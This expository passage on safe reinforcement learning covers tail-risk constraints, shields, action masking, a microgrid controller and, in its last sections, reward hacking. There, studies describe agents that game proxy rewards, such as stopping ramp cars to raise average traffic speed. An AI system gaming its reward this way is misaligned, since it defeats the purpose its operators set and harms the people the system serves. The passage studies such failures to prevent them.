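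For larger problems, designers use simulation instead. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates many runs of a policy, sorts the results from best to worst and checks the one at the required rank. With 1,000 simulated days and $\delta = 1\%$, the 990th-lowest shortage would have to be within the limit. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its estimate is noisy because it depends on only the few worst days.

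### What limiting the tail costs in practice

Agents trained to limit their average cost often go far over the limit in their worst episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used three simulated tasks, in which a robot moves among hazards, to test five standard methods for limiting expected cost. The budget was 25 units per 1,000-step episode. Over the worst 10% of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

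The limit on average cost isn't the only problem, because most of these policies also exceeded it. On the easiest task, the three methods with the highest returns (about 25) had mean costs of 47 to 52. Only CPO met the limit, with a mean cost of 19, but its return was 2.9 and the worst tenth of its episodes had a mean cost of 139.

The researchers then tried four stronger approaches on that task, including CVaR-based penalties and adding the remaining budget to the agent's state. As they penalised cost more heavily, return fell towards zero, but the worst outcomes remained unsafe, with cost averaging above about 130 over the worst tenth.

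Results were quite different for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own method penalises each action by the average over the worst quarter of its predicted costs. On the HalfCheetah task, its policies earned a reward of 2,868 with no violations. An ordinary Lagrangian method earned 3,255, about 13% more, but its mean cost was 308, against a budget of 25. On Hopper, the policies with a safe tail earned more than twice as much as the Lagrangian ones. These comparisons are rough because each method had only three training runs, and results differed widely between runs.

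The CVaR penalty may not be what kept the tail within the budget. On both tasks, a version that penalised the plain average also did this, as did ordinary Lagrangian agents trained against a lower average budget, although the researchers trained only one of each. Someone who needs to limit the tail could reasonably try lowering the average budget first, since that needs no new algorithm.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control of the tail depends on whether episodes that are both safe and successful happen often enough. With their method, nearly all walking and running episodes were both, but on one hazard task only 7% of episodes were even safe. The explanation fits all eight tasks they compared. However, all the tasks where the method controlled the tail involved walking or running, and all those where it failed involved hazards, so some other difference between the two groups could be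 responsible.

It may also explain why the remaining budget worked for Sootla and colleagues on a similar navigation task but failed here. They set the budget at the average cost of an unconstrained agent, which leaves plenty of room for runs that are safe and successful. Even so, their agents gave up some average return, because in a few runs the agents put safety far ahead of the task.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven methods on five tasks, training each method five times per task. Of the 175 final policies, 18 (about 10%) kept their average cost within the limit but had a tail cost above it. The more cautious methods often earned much less reward. On a running task called Ant, a Lagrangian method earned a reward of 3,943 with a tail cost of 0.54 per step, while a method that gives extra weight to the worst runs earned 910 with a tail cost of 0.07 per step.

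On Hopper, the same tail-weighted method had a return of 607 and a tail cost of 0.009, while another method that limits CVaR had a return of 3,129 and a tail cost of 0.016. Five times the return for such a small difference in tail cost suggests that much of the lost return came from the algorithm rather than from the safety requirement. The study used artificial costs and defined the tail as the worst of 20 test episodes, so the exact figures mean little for a real plant.

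### When the estimated probabilities are wrong

All these calculations rely on transition probabilities estimated from data or built into a simulator. Suppose the model gives the day with a 100 kWh shortage a probability of 1%, but the true probability is 2%. The expected shortage is then 2 kWh instead of 1, and the CVaR over the worst 5% of days is 40 kWh instead of 20. The probability of losing more than 10 kWh is 2%, so a policy that just met a 1% chance constraint in the model violates it in the village.

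If the model misplaces a probability of $\Delta$ and the daily cost ranges from 0 to $L$, the expected cost can be wrong by up to $\Delta L$. The CVaR can be wrong by up to $\Delta L/\alpha$, because its formula divides an expectation by $\alpha$. For the worst 5% of days, this bound is twenty times as large as the bound for expected cost. Choosing a smaller $\alpha$ therefore makes the limit stricter but the CVaR estimate less reliable.

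Small errors in the risk per step also add up. If the chance of losing supply in any one minute is 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing it at least once in a day is 1.4%. At 2 in 100,000, it is 2.8%. The difference is too small to notice in a week of data, but only the lower rate meets a daily limit of 2%.

Chance constraints are sensitive to small model errors when a policy operates close to the threshold. A policy that loses exactly 10 kWh every day never exceeds a limit of 10 kWh. If demand is slightly higher than the model assumed and the policy loses 10.1 kWh, it exceeds the limit every day. The probability of violation rises from 0 to 100%, although the expected cost and the CVaR rise by only 0.1 kWh. A margin below the threshold is therefore worth some loss in performance.

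A designer can try to find out where the model has too little data. Hou and colleagues train five networks to predict future cost and penalise actions on which the five disagree. When they removed part of the training data, disagreement rose in the missing region, so it is a useful warning of gaps in the data. But it doesn't measure the risk of a rare bad outcome, because five well-trained networks can agree on the average cost of an action that occasionally ends in disaster.

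Almost-sure limits are sensitive to different model errors. The 100 kWh day breaks an almost-sure limit of 10 whether its probability is 1% or 2%. In McMahan's formulation, the worst-case cost depends only on which transitions have a probability above zero. The model therefore doesn't need accurate probabilities, but it has to include every transition that can happen.

Such a list is hard to get from data, because an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work on learning the smallest budget that a policy can keep with certainty. That earlier work's guarantees assume that every possible event has at least some known minimum probability, so that enough samples will reveal all of them, but wind has no such minimum. If the simulator never produces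 a sudden 250 kW drop, a policy that leaves the village dark when one occurs can still satisfy every limit in the model with probability one. A method that blocks dangerous actions would also allow that policy if the method relied on the same model.

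## How can rules that must never be broken be enforced?

Training against a constraint teaches an agent to avoid breaching it, but the trained agent can still do so. For a rule that must always hold, engineers can add a separate component that checks each action before the plant carries it out. This component can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, replace a proposed action with the nearest allowed one, or use a model to plan ahead. These methods differ mainly in how much the designer has to know about the plant.

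### Masking forbidden actions

When there are only a few actions, a policy network usually gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

*Action masking* leaves forbidden actions out of this calculation. Suppose the microgrid agent's scores for starting a generator, stopping one and doing neither are 0, 2 and 1, which gives probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%. If the running generator started ten minutes ago and must run for at least 30, the mask removes "stop", and the probabilities rise to 27% for starting a generator and 73% for doing neither.

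Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed theoretically that masking invalid actions during training doesn't bias the policy gradient, the estimated direction in which to adjust the network. They also found that masking matters more as the number of invalid actions grows.

A mask needs a list of the allowed actions in every state. That list is easy to write for a minimum running time, but a mask that checks only the present can let the plant reach a state where no action is allowed. Each generator in the microgrid has to produce at least 120 kW once it has warmed up. If both started within the last half hour, demand has dropped to 180 kW and the battery is full, neither can stop and they produce 60 kW that can be neither used nor stored. The mistake was starting the second generator. A designer who uses a simple mask therefore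 has to decide which rule to relax when no allowed action is left.

### Moving to the nearest allowed action

A mask can't list every possible setting of a continuous control, such as battery power. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) instead uses *projection*, which replaces a forbidden action with the closest allowed one.

Their method predicts how an action will change a measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre, one step later. If $\bar c(s)$ is the current reading and $C$ its limit, the prediction is

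$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a,$$

where a neural network trained on past data supplies the sensitivities $g(s)$. If the agent proposes $\mu$, the allowed action closest to it is

$$a^* = \mu - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top \mu - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. Suppose a data centre is at 26°C with a limit of 27°C, and the agent proposes turning down two cooling fans by 4 and 2 units. If each unit of reduction adds 0.3°C for the first fan and 0.4°C for the second, the temperature would reach 28°C. The excess is 1 and $g^\top g = 0.25$, so $\lambda = 4$. The corrected action turns the fans down by 2.8 and 0.4 units, which brings the temperature to exactly 27°C.

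Dalal and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without hitting a boundary. The agent committed no violations in any of the ten training runs on each task. When the researchers instead penalised the agent for approaching the boundary, it committed many violations at every margin they tried. The zero count excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task used to collect training data, some of which could end in a violation. On a real plant, the researchers expect a cautious backup controller to take over at a stricter limit during data collection.

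The formula assumes that an allowed action exists and that at most one limit matters at a time. If two limits matter, correcting for one can break the other. The formula may also give an action the equipment can't perform, because the calculation doesn't include the range of the controls. And since the method looks only one step ahead, it suits systems that respond quickly and whose limits leave some slack. It couldn't start a generator in the microgrid three minutes before the village needs it.

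### Writing a rule that a computer can check

Planning ahead requires a precise statement of the rule. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) provides one by adding a few operators to ordinary logic. $G$ means "always", $F$ means "eventually", $X$ means "at the next step" and $U$ means "until". With one-minute steps, "after a start, run for at least an hour" becomes

$$G\big[(\neg\text{on} \wedge X\,\text{on}) \rightarrow (X^2\,\text{on} \wedge X^3\,\text{on} \wedge \dots \wedge X^{60}\,\text{on})\big].$$

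The symbol $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and", and $X^2$ means "two steps from now". The formula requires that whenever the generator is off one minute and on the next, it stays on for the following 59 minutes. A computer can check this just by counting the minutes since the last start. Writing the formula also exposes gaps in the English version of the rule. Someone has to decide whether the three-minute warm-up counts as "on", and whether a fire justifies stopping early.

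### A shield that plans ahead

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from such a rule and a rough model of the plant, called an *abstraction*. As with an almost-sure limit, the model needs no probabilities but must include everything the plant can do. The computation treats control as a game against an opponent who chooses the worst events the abstraction allows:

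1. List every combination of plant condition and progress through the rule, such as "level 50 litres, valve opened one second ago".
2. Delete the combinations in which the rule is already broken.
3. Delete any combination in which the opponent has a move that leaves the controller no action leading to a remaining combination.
4. Repeat the third step until there is nothing more to delete.

The shield then allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the plant within the remaining combinations.

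The example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never run dry or overflow. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw 0 to 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The game has 602 combinations, and its solution includes two thresholds that were not written into the rule. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 would fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because users can draw 3 litres while it is closed for three seconds.

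A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, as a mask does, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield uses the highest-ranked safe one. Either way, at least one action is always available, because the construction keeps only combinations that have one. If it deletes the plant's starting condition, no controller can guarantee the rule, and the designer learns this before deployment.

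The guarantee holds only while the plant behaves as the abstraction allows. If the plant does something the abstraction rules out, the construction treats the game as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. An operator would want an alarm and a switch to the base policy at that point.

This method handles rules whose violation always becomes visible after a finite time. It doesn't cover a rule like "eventually service the generator", because the service could always happen later. *Follow the STARs* (2025) builds shields that cover both kinds of rule and step in only when a rule would otherwise certainly be broken.

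### The rules of a remote microgrid

A real plant has many rules, and one game covering all of them could be very large. Nekoei and colleagues divide the microgrid into *shielded controller units*. Each unit handles the rules that concern one group of devices, and two units may overlap only if one contains the other.

| Unit | Rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Charge stays between 10% and 90%, or down to 5% in an emergency | Trims the requested power |
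| Each generator | Warm up for 3 minutes and cool down for 5; run for at least 30 minutes; produce 120–400 kW, or 440 in an emergency; average at most 70% of nominal capacity over the last 48 hours of operation | Overrides early stops and trims the power |
| Generator pair | The second runs only if the first does; both carry the same percentage of their capacity | Starts or stops one at a time and splits the load |
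| Whole microgrid | Supply equals demand every minute; use wind before fuel | Sets each device's power and checks that the system can recover |

Every unit contains a *digital twin*, a simulation of its devices kept up to date by sensor readings. A command passes from the top unit down to the devices, and each unit corrects it to comply with its own rules. The higher units simulate the lower ones, so they don't send commands that a lower unit would reject. The rules settle most decisions, so the agent makes only two each minute, one about the battery and one about the generators.

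Wind and demand are random, and a generator that has just received a stop command can't deliver full power for eight minutes. Before accepting a start or stop command, the top unit therefore runs two simulations of the next nine minutes, both with orders to start generators in every minute after the first. In the first simulation, demand rises and wind falls at their fastest historical rates towards their historical extremes, and the agent drains the battery as fast as it can, but emergency reserves can be used. In the second, wind and demand stay constant and the reserves can't be used. If either simulation ends in a shortage, the unit replaces the command with the most similar one that passes. The check ignores the forecasts, so a bad forecast can't weaken it.

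For example, suppose one generator is running, there is no wind, demand is 320 kW and the agent chooses to stop the generator. The battery would have to supply 320 kW for five minutes and 220 kW for the three minutes of warm-up, using about 6% of its capacity, including losses. If the battery is 12% full, it would fall below its normal floor of 10%, so the unit blocks the stop. If it is 20% full, the stop passes both simulations. Even if demand jumped straight to its maximum of 540 kW, the battery would end above 9%, within the emergency reserve.

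The researchers trained agents for 100,000 simulated minutes, with ten training runs, and tested them on 100 days spread over ten months. They compared the agents with the industrial rule described earlier and with simple policies, including one that acted at random. The trained agents burned 24% less fuel than the industrial rule with similar battery wear, and the researchers verified that the shielded controllers broke none of the constraints. The random policy did badly even with the shields, because the shields only enforce the constraints and don't make a policy efficient.

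When the nine-minute check was removed, the industrial rule still worked, but several other policies ran short of power. Agents trained without the check, and penalised for shortages instead, used more fuel than the shielded agents and still had occasional shortages. Agents trained with Lagrange multipliers avoided shortages but also used more fuel than the shielded agents. This is good evidence that the shield helped learning, since the agents could focus on fuel while the check protected the power supply.

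The digital twins matched the simulated devices exactly, which made the test easier for the shield, since a real battery won't match its twin so well. The shield's worst case is based on historical rates of change. If those came from the same year of data as the test days, as seems likely, the test couldn't include a fall in wind faster than the shield assumed. The guarantee covers everything up to the worst weather on record, which is a sensible standard, but a blackout remains possible.

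### Which temporal rules can an agent learn?

Alshiekh and colleagues need an abstraction because an agent can't always learn a temporal rule's consequences from experience. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied agents that try to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. They found that a finite amount of experience can guarantee a policy close to the best, with a chosen level of confidence, only for formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle, such as "stay on for the next hour". This guarantee is impossible in general for "never fail" and "eventually reach the goal".

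The proof uses an agent with two switches. Each press usually does nothing, but with a tiny probability $p$ the right switch leads to permanent success and the wrong one to permanent failure. An agent that always presses the same switch is therefore certain to reach that switch's outcome eventually. The probability of seeing anything informative in $N$ presses is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a billion, a million presses give a 0.1% chance of learning which switch is which, and for any fixed $N$, a small enough $p$ makes this chance arbitrarily close to zero.

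A fixed horizon removes the difficulty in theory because an event too rare to learn about within that time is also too rare to matter much. With one press a minute, the wrong switch has about a 0.00014% chance of causing a failure on a given day. But a fixed horizon may not help an operator who cares about a plant's whole lifetime. Over 20 years the chance is about 1%, and finding the right switch by trial would take around a billion minutes, or 1,900 years.

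Yang and colleagues list other ways to avoid the result, such as making assumptions about the environment, accepting a confidence interval that may be useless, or changing the objective. A shield relies on a strong assumption about the environment, since its designer has to specify in advance everything that can happen.

### Earning reward while a rule holds with certainty

*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that must satisfy a temporal rule with probability one and earn as much discounted reward as it can. ω-regular rules include everything that LTL can express. For a rule of the form "never enter these states", a best policy exists if any policy can keep the rule, but for other rules a best policy may not exist.

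Suppose a generator must eventually go for an overhaul, and it earns a reward every month until then and nothing afterwards. Delaying the overhaul by another month always earns more, but never going breaks the rule, so no permitted plan is best. An operator can fix this by setting a deadline.

Zeitler and colleagues prove that near-best policies exist and that, given a full model, a computer can find one in polynomial time. The policy pursues reward for a certain number of steps, staying in states from which it can still satisfy the rule, and then switches to satisfying it. When there is no model, they train with a penalty at the final step $T$ if the agent hasn't met the rule:

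$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. After discounting, this cancels the most that any run could have earned. It doesn't rule out gambling, though. An agent could still accept a 1% chance of failing if that raised its return by more than 1% of the maximum.

In three simulated tasks, aircraft had to follow a leader, keep a safe distance and visit a target region. The standard algorithm PPO, trained with this penalty, produced a policy with a 100% success rate on each task. CPO's success rates were 100%, 0% and 12%, although it had only a quarter as much training. These figures are for the best policy each method found. A hundred flights without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

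### What enforcement does to the agent

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to behave safely. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the training algorithm can credit the proposed action with the reward that followed. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing it, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe actions are likely to be part of its best policy. The algorithm can instead penalize the rejected action, but this doesn't guarantee a safe final policy either. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. A record of zero violations describes the agent and shield together, so an operator should also count how often the shield replaces an action.

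Projection's formula implies a similar effect. Once a proposed action is over the limit, pushing it further over in the direction $g$ changes neither the corrected action nor the reward, so a gradient computed through the correction doesn't push the agent back towards the allowed region. However, Dalal and colleagues found that corrections became less frequent during training on one of the spaceship tasks, so the agent can still learn to avoid the walls.

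Penalising the agent each time the shield corrects it can make its policy worse. Nekoei and colleagues found that penalised agents kept generators on longer than necessary. The agent trained with the shield but without penalties performed best. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent to find the best route ranked three actions and was not penalised for unsafe ones.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that when an agent trained without a mask learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, it can also become much less likely to choose that action in unvisited states where it is valid, because the network uses the same features for both. For example, a microgrid agent that learned not to stop a generator within half an hour of starting it might then keep it running all night.

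Alshiekh and colleagues show that an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges with a shield in place, because the plant and the shield together form another such problem. This requires the agent to observe the shield's internal state, such as the minutes since the last start, and the shield to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule.

The best policy in the new problem may still be worse than the best safe policy for the real plant. The water tank's shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because inflow might reach 2 litres a second, but opening it at 96 litres would be safe if inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second. The shield interferes only as much as its abstraction requires, so a cruder abstraction means more interference. In the microgrid, planning for the fastest fall in wind on record must sometimes keep a generator running unnecessarily. The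 24% saving shows that plenty of room remained for improvement, but the study didn't measure how much more a less cautious shield would have saved.

### A wrong rule is enforced just as strictly

A shield enforces the rule as written. The microgrid's battery rule allows the charge to fall to 5% in an emergency. If the author had left out this exception and written "never below 10%", the shield would have blacked out the village even though the battery still held enough usable charge to meet average demand for six minutes, twice as long as a generator takes to warm up.

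The generators' starting order is another example. The second generator may run only if the first is running, so that the existing control system can take over when necessary. If the first generator broke down, the shield would keep the second off, even if the village then ran short of power, which would break the more important rule that supply must equal demand. The study's tests could not have revealed this because the simulated generators never break down.

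If a rule is wrong, an agent trained with a penalty can still break it when obeying it would lose more reward than the penalty. A shield removes that option, so its rules need more careful review than the terms of a reward. Nekoei and colleagues' design makes this review easier because an engineer can read each unit's rules separately. Unwritten rules are harder to review, and some methods try to infer them from demonstrations by experienced operators.

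## How does a policy come to score well and still fail its purpose?

A policy can obey every written rule and earn a high reward while the system it runs gets worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to drive a few of the cars at a simulated motorway junction, where traffic from an on-ramp has to merge. The true objective was mainly to keep journeys short, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed motorway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the motorway flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

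Average speed can rise while the average journey gets longer, as an invented example shows. Suppose 18 cars are on a three-kilometre stretch of motorway, and two more need to join from a ramp and travel the same distance. If the two merge, the motorway cars drive at 24 metres per second and the merging cars average 15. The average speed is 23.1 metres per second and the average journey takes 132.5 seconds. If the two stop on the ramp, the others drive at 30 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 27. But after an hour the stopped cars have each waited 3,600 seconds, so the average journey time is already 450 seconds and still growing. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share of the total, but it can raise the average journey time without limit.

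### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong boundaries

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three types, each of which can occur in traffic control:

- *Misweighting*: the reward includes the right quantities but values them wrongly. For example, a city wants short journeys and little hard acceleration, which raises emissions, but the reward gives acceleration too small a penalty.
- *Wrong ontology*: the reward uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time.
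- *Wrong scope*: the reward measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. If a city measures speed only on its motorways, an agent can push the congestion onto local streets.

They tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. The traffic environment included the junction and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In the pandemic environment, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent saw each day's test results and could raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing rules on a five-stage scale. In the glucose environment, the agent chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment was Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

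| Environment | Fault in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of journey time | Ontology | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
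| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontology | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontology | Yes, gradually |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards led to a fall, compared with four of the other five. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the earlier microgrid example suggests a reason for the difference. The agent there became careful once the penalty passed 100 litres per minute of shortage. An operator who values a minute at 4,380 litres but writes 110 still gets the careful policy, even though the weight is wrong by a factor of 40. Writing 90 produces the fuel-saving policy instead. A wrong weight may therefore do no harm until it crosses a switching point. Leaving shortages out of the reward sets the penalty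 to zero, which is on the wrong side of every such point.

### More capable agents, worse results

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit these faults more, mainly by varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the nine cases, including the ramp, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular size as the agent changed to a different kind of behaviour. The researchers call this a *phase transition*. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted these drops, so the researchers also tried out detectors for such shifts.

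A larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, so the researchers checked three other kinds of capability:

- *Precision*: they rounded the cars' accelerations to multiples of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
- *Information*: they gave the pandemic agent more test results. The proxy reward again stayed similar, and the true reward fell slightly.
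- *Training time*: in Riverraid, under a reward that gave smooth flying too little weight, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. Larger networks had caused no such fall with this kind of fault, so a reward that passes one test of capability can fail another.

Whether some of these results count as failures depends on the true reward the researchers chose. In the pandemic environment, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many health officials would call that good policy. It scored badly on the true reward, which included the political damage from restricting people before they can see many infections.

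In the glucose environment, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents about one visit per 4,200 units. It prevented fewer than that, so the treatment fails a patient whose true objective is low cost. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true objective and a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. An operator has to decide whether health or cost is the goal before anyone can judge whether the agent has hacked its reward.

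Later work has confirmed some of the findings of these 2022 experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the speed reward, the pandemic reward without political cost and the reversed glucose reward, and all three did much worse than a base policy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues found in many small problems that the true reward can rise and then fall as an agent optimises a proxy harder. Neither study repeated the comparison of network sizes, so the evidence that larger networks worsen the problem still comes mainly from the original experiments.

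### When is a proxy good enough?

Agents can hack a proxy reward even when it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and measured the correlation between the two. It was clearly positive in most of the environments, even when the agent was hacking the reward, and negative only for the speed reward at the junction. Correlations were also lower for fully trained agents than for agents that had completed less than 1% of their training, so a designer who checks a proxy against early behaviour will tend to overestimate how good it is.

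Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe however the agent optimises them. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J(\pi, R_1) < J(\pi', R_1) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi, R_2) > J(\pi', R_2).$$

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are *unhackable* if improving a policy on the proxy can never make it worse on the true reward.

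Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each, cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5, scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3. If the kitchen were worth only 2, the same proxy would be unhackable.

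The proxy that ignores the kitchen stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. It scores lower on the proxy (0.4) but higher on the true reward (1.4).

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the agent may use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, so changing the policy shifts time from some states and actions to others, and this shift changes the return under each reward. Unless exactly the same shifts raise both returns, some small shift raises one and lowers the other, and a stochastic policy can make shifts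 as small as it likes. Limiting the agent to policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, but if it is limited to a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable pair of rewards always exists.

By this standard, almost every reward an engineer writes is hackable. That is a good reason not to trust a proxy completely, but it doesn't help with choosing between two proxies. The definition also doesn't account for which policies a training algorithm is likely to find, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative.

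Laidlaw and colleagues use a definition that depends on a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A proxy $\tilde R$ has to be correlated with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0,$$

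where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The proxy is hackable if this is true of a policy that is optimal for it.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would seriously propose, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the base policy means a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one.

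A proxy can be unsafe even when it correlates perfectly with the true reward. Suppose the true reward penalises fuel use and shortages, while the proxy penalises only fuel use. In the village whose cautious staff never lose supply, the two rewards are always equal, so $r = 1$, and nobody could tell from the staff's records that turning off the generators would maximise the proxy.

The definition also depends on how good the base policy is. If the village already loses power every week under that policy, a new controller can neglect the supply badly without counting as a reward hacker. An operator who claims "no reward hacking" should therefore name the base policy used for comparison.

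### How far the true reward fell

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in Pan and colleagues' three practical environments. Their base policies imitated a standard model of human driving for traffic, a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies for the pandemic, and an insulin controller tuned by the simulator's original designers for glucose. Under each base policy, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward. They then trained some agents on the proxy alone and, for comparison, others on the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

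| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −43.4 |

The units differ between environments, but each loss can be compared with the gain available from training on the true reward. In traffic, training on the true reward gained 1,350 over the base policy, while training on the proxy lost 55,100, about 41 times as much. The loss was 18 times the available gain in the glucose environment and 1.8 times in the pandemic environment. In traffic and glucose, at least, an operator who switched from the base policy to a proxy-trained agent would have risked losing far more than they could have gained.

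These figures show how bad hacking can get, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, because Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings to make the agents optimise the proxies thoroughly. They wanted hacking to occur so that they could test ways of preventing it. The traffic figure also depends on how long the simulation runs, because the cars on the ramp keep waiting until it ends.

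### Why optimisation helps before it harms

In many of these cases the proxy was useful for a while. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. Karwowski and colleagues explain it using the shape of the set of possible policies.

Each policy is a point in the region of occupancy measures described earlier, a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected return is how far its point lies in that direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, moving the policy in the proxy's direction also raises its true return. But the policy eventually reaches a face of the solid. To raise the proxy return further, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true return.

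The microgrid gives a two-dimensional version of this picture. Let $x$ be the fuel a policy saves and $y$ the reserve power it keeps ready, both in convenient units and averaged over time. Suppose the plant can achieve any combination with $x \ge 0$, $y \ge 0$ and $x + y \le 4$. The proxy is $x$, and the true reward is $x + 3y$. The base policy is wasteful, saving no fuel and keeping a reserve of 2.

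| Policy | Fuel saved $x$ | Reserve $y$ | Proxy $x$ | True reward $x + 3y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| All waste removed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Best for the proxy | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At first the agent saves fuel by cutting waste, without reducing the reserve, and the true reward rises from 6 to 8. Then the agent reaches the limit $x + y = 4$, where saving each further unit of fuel reduces the reserve by one unit. The proxy reward keeps rising at the same rate, but the true reward now falls by 2 for every unit saved and ends below the base policy's. The proxy reward alone doesn't show when the agent has reached the limit.

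Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. They used small grid worlds, tree-shaped problems and problems with random transitions. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, made proxies that blended each pair in different proportions, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step, for example by shrinking a bonus for acting randomly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the effect was milder for agents that discount future rewards heavily. The pattern can therefore occur without a simulator bug or a carelessly designed example. The 19.3% isn't an estimate of the risk in practice, because random pairs of rewards don't resemble the proxies engineers write.

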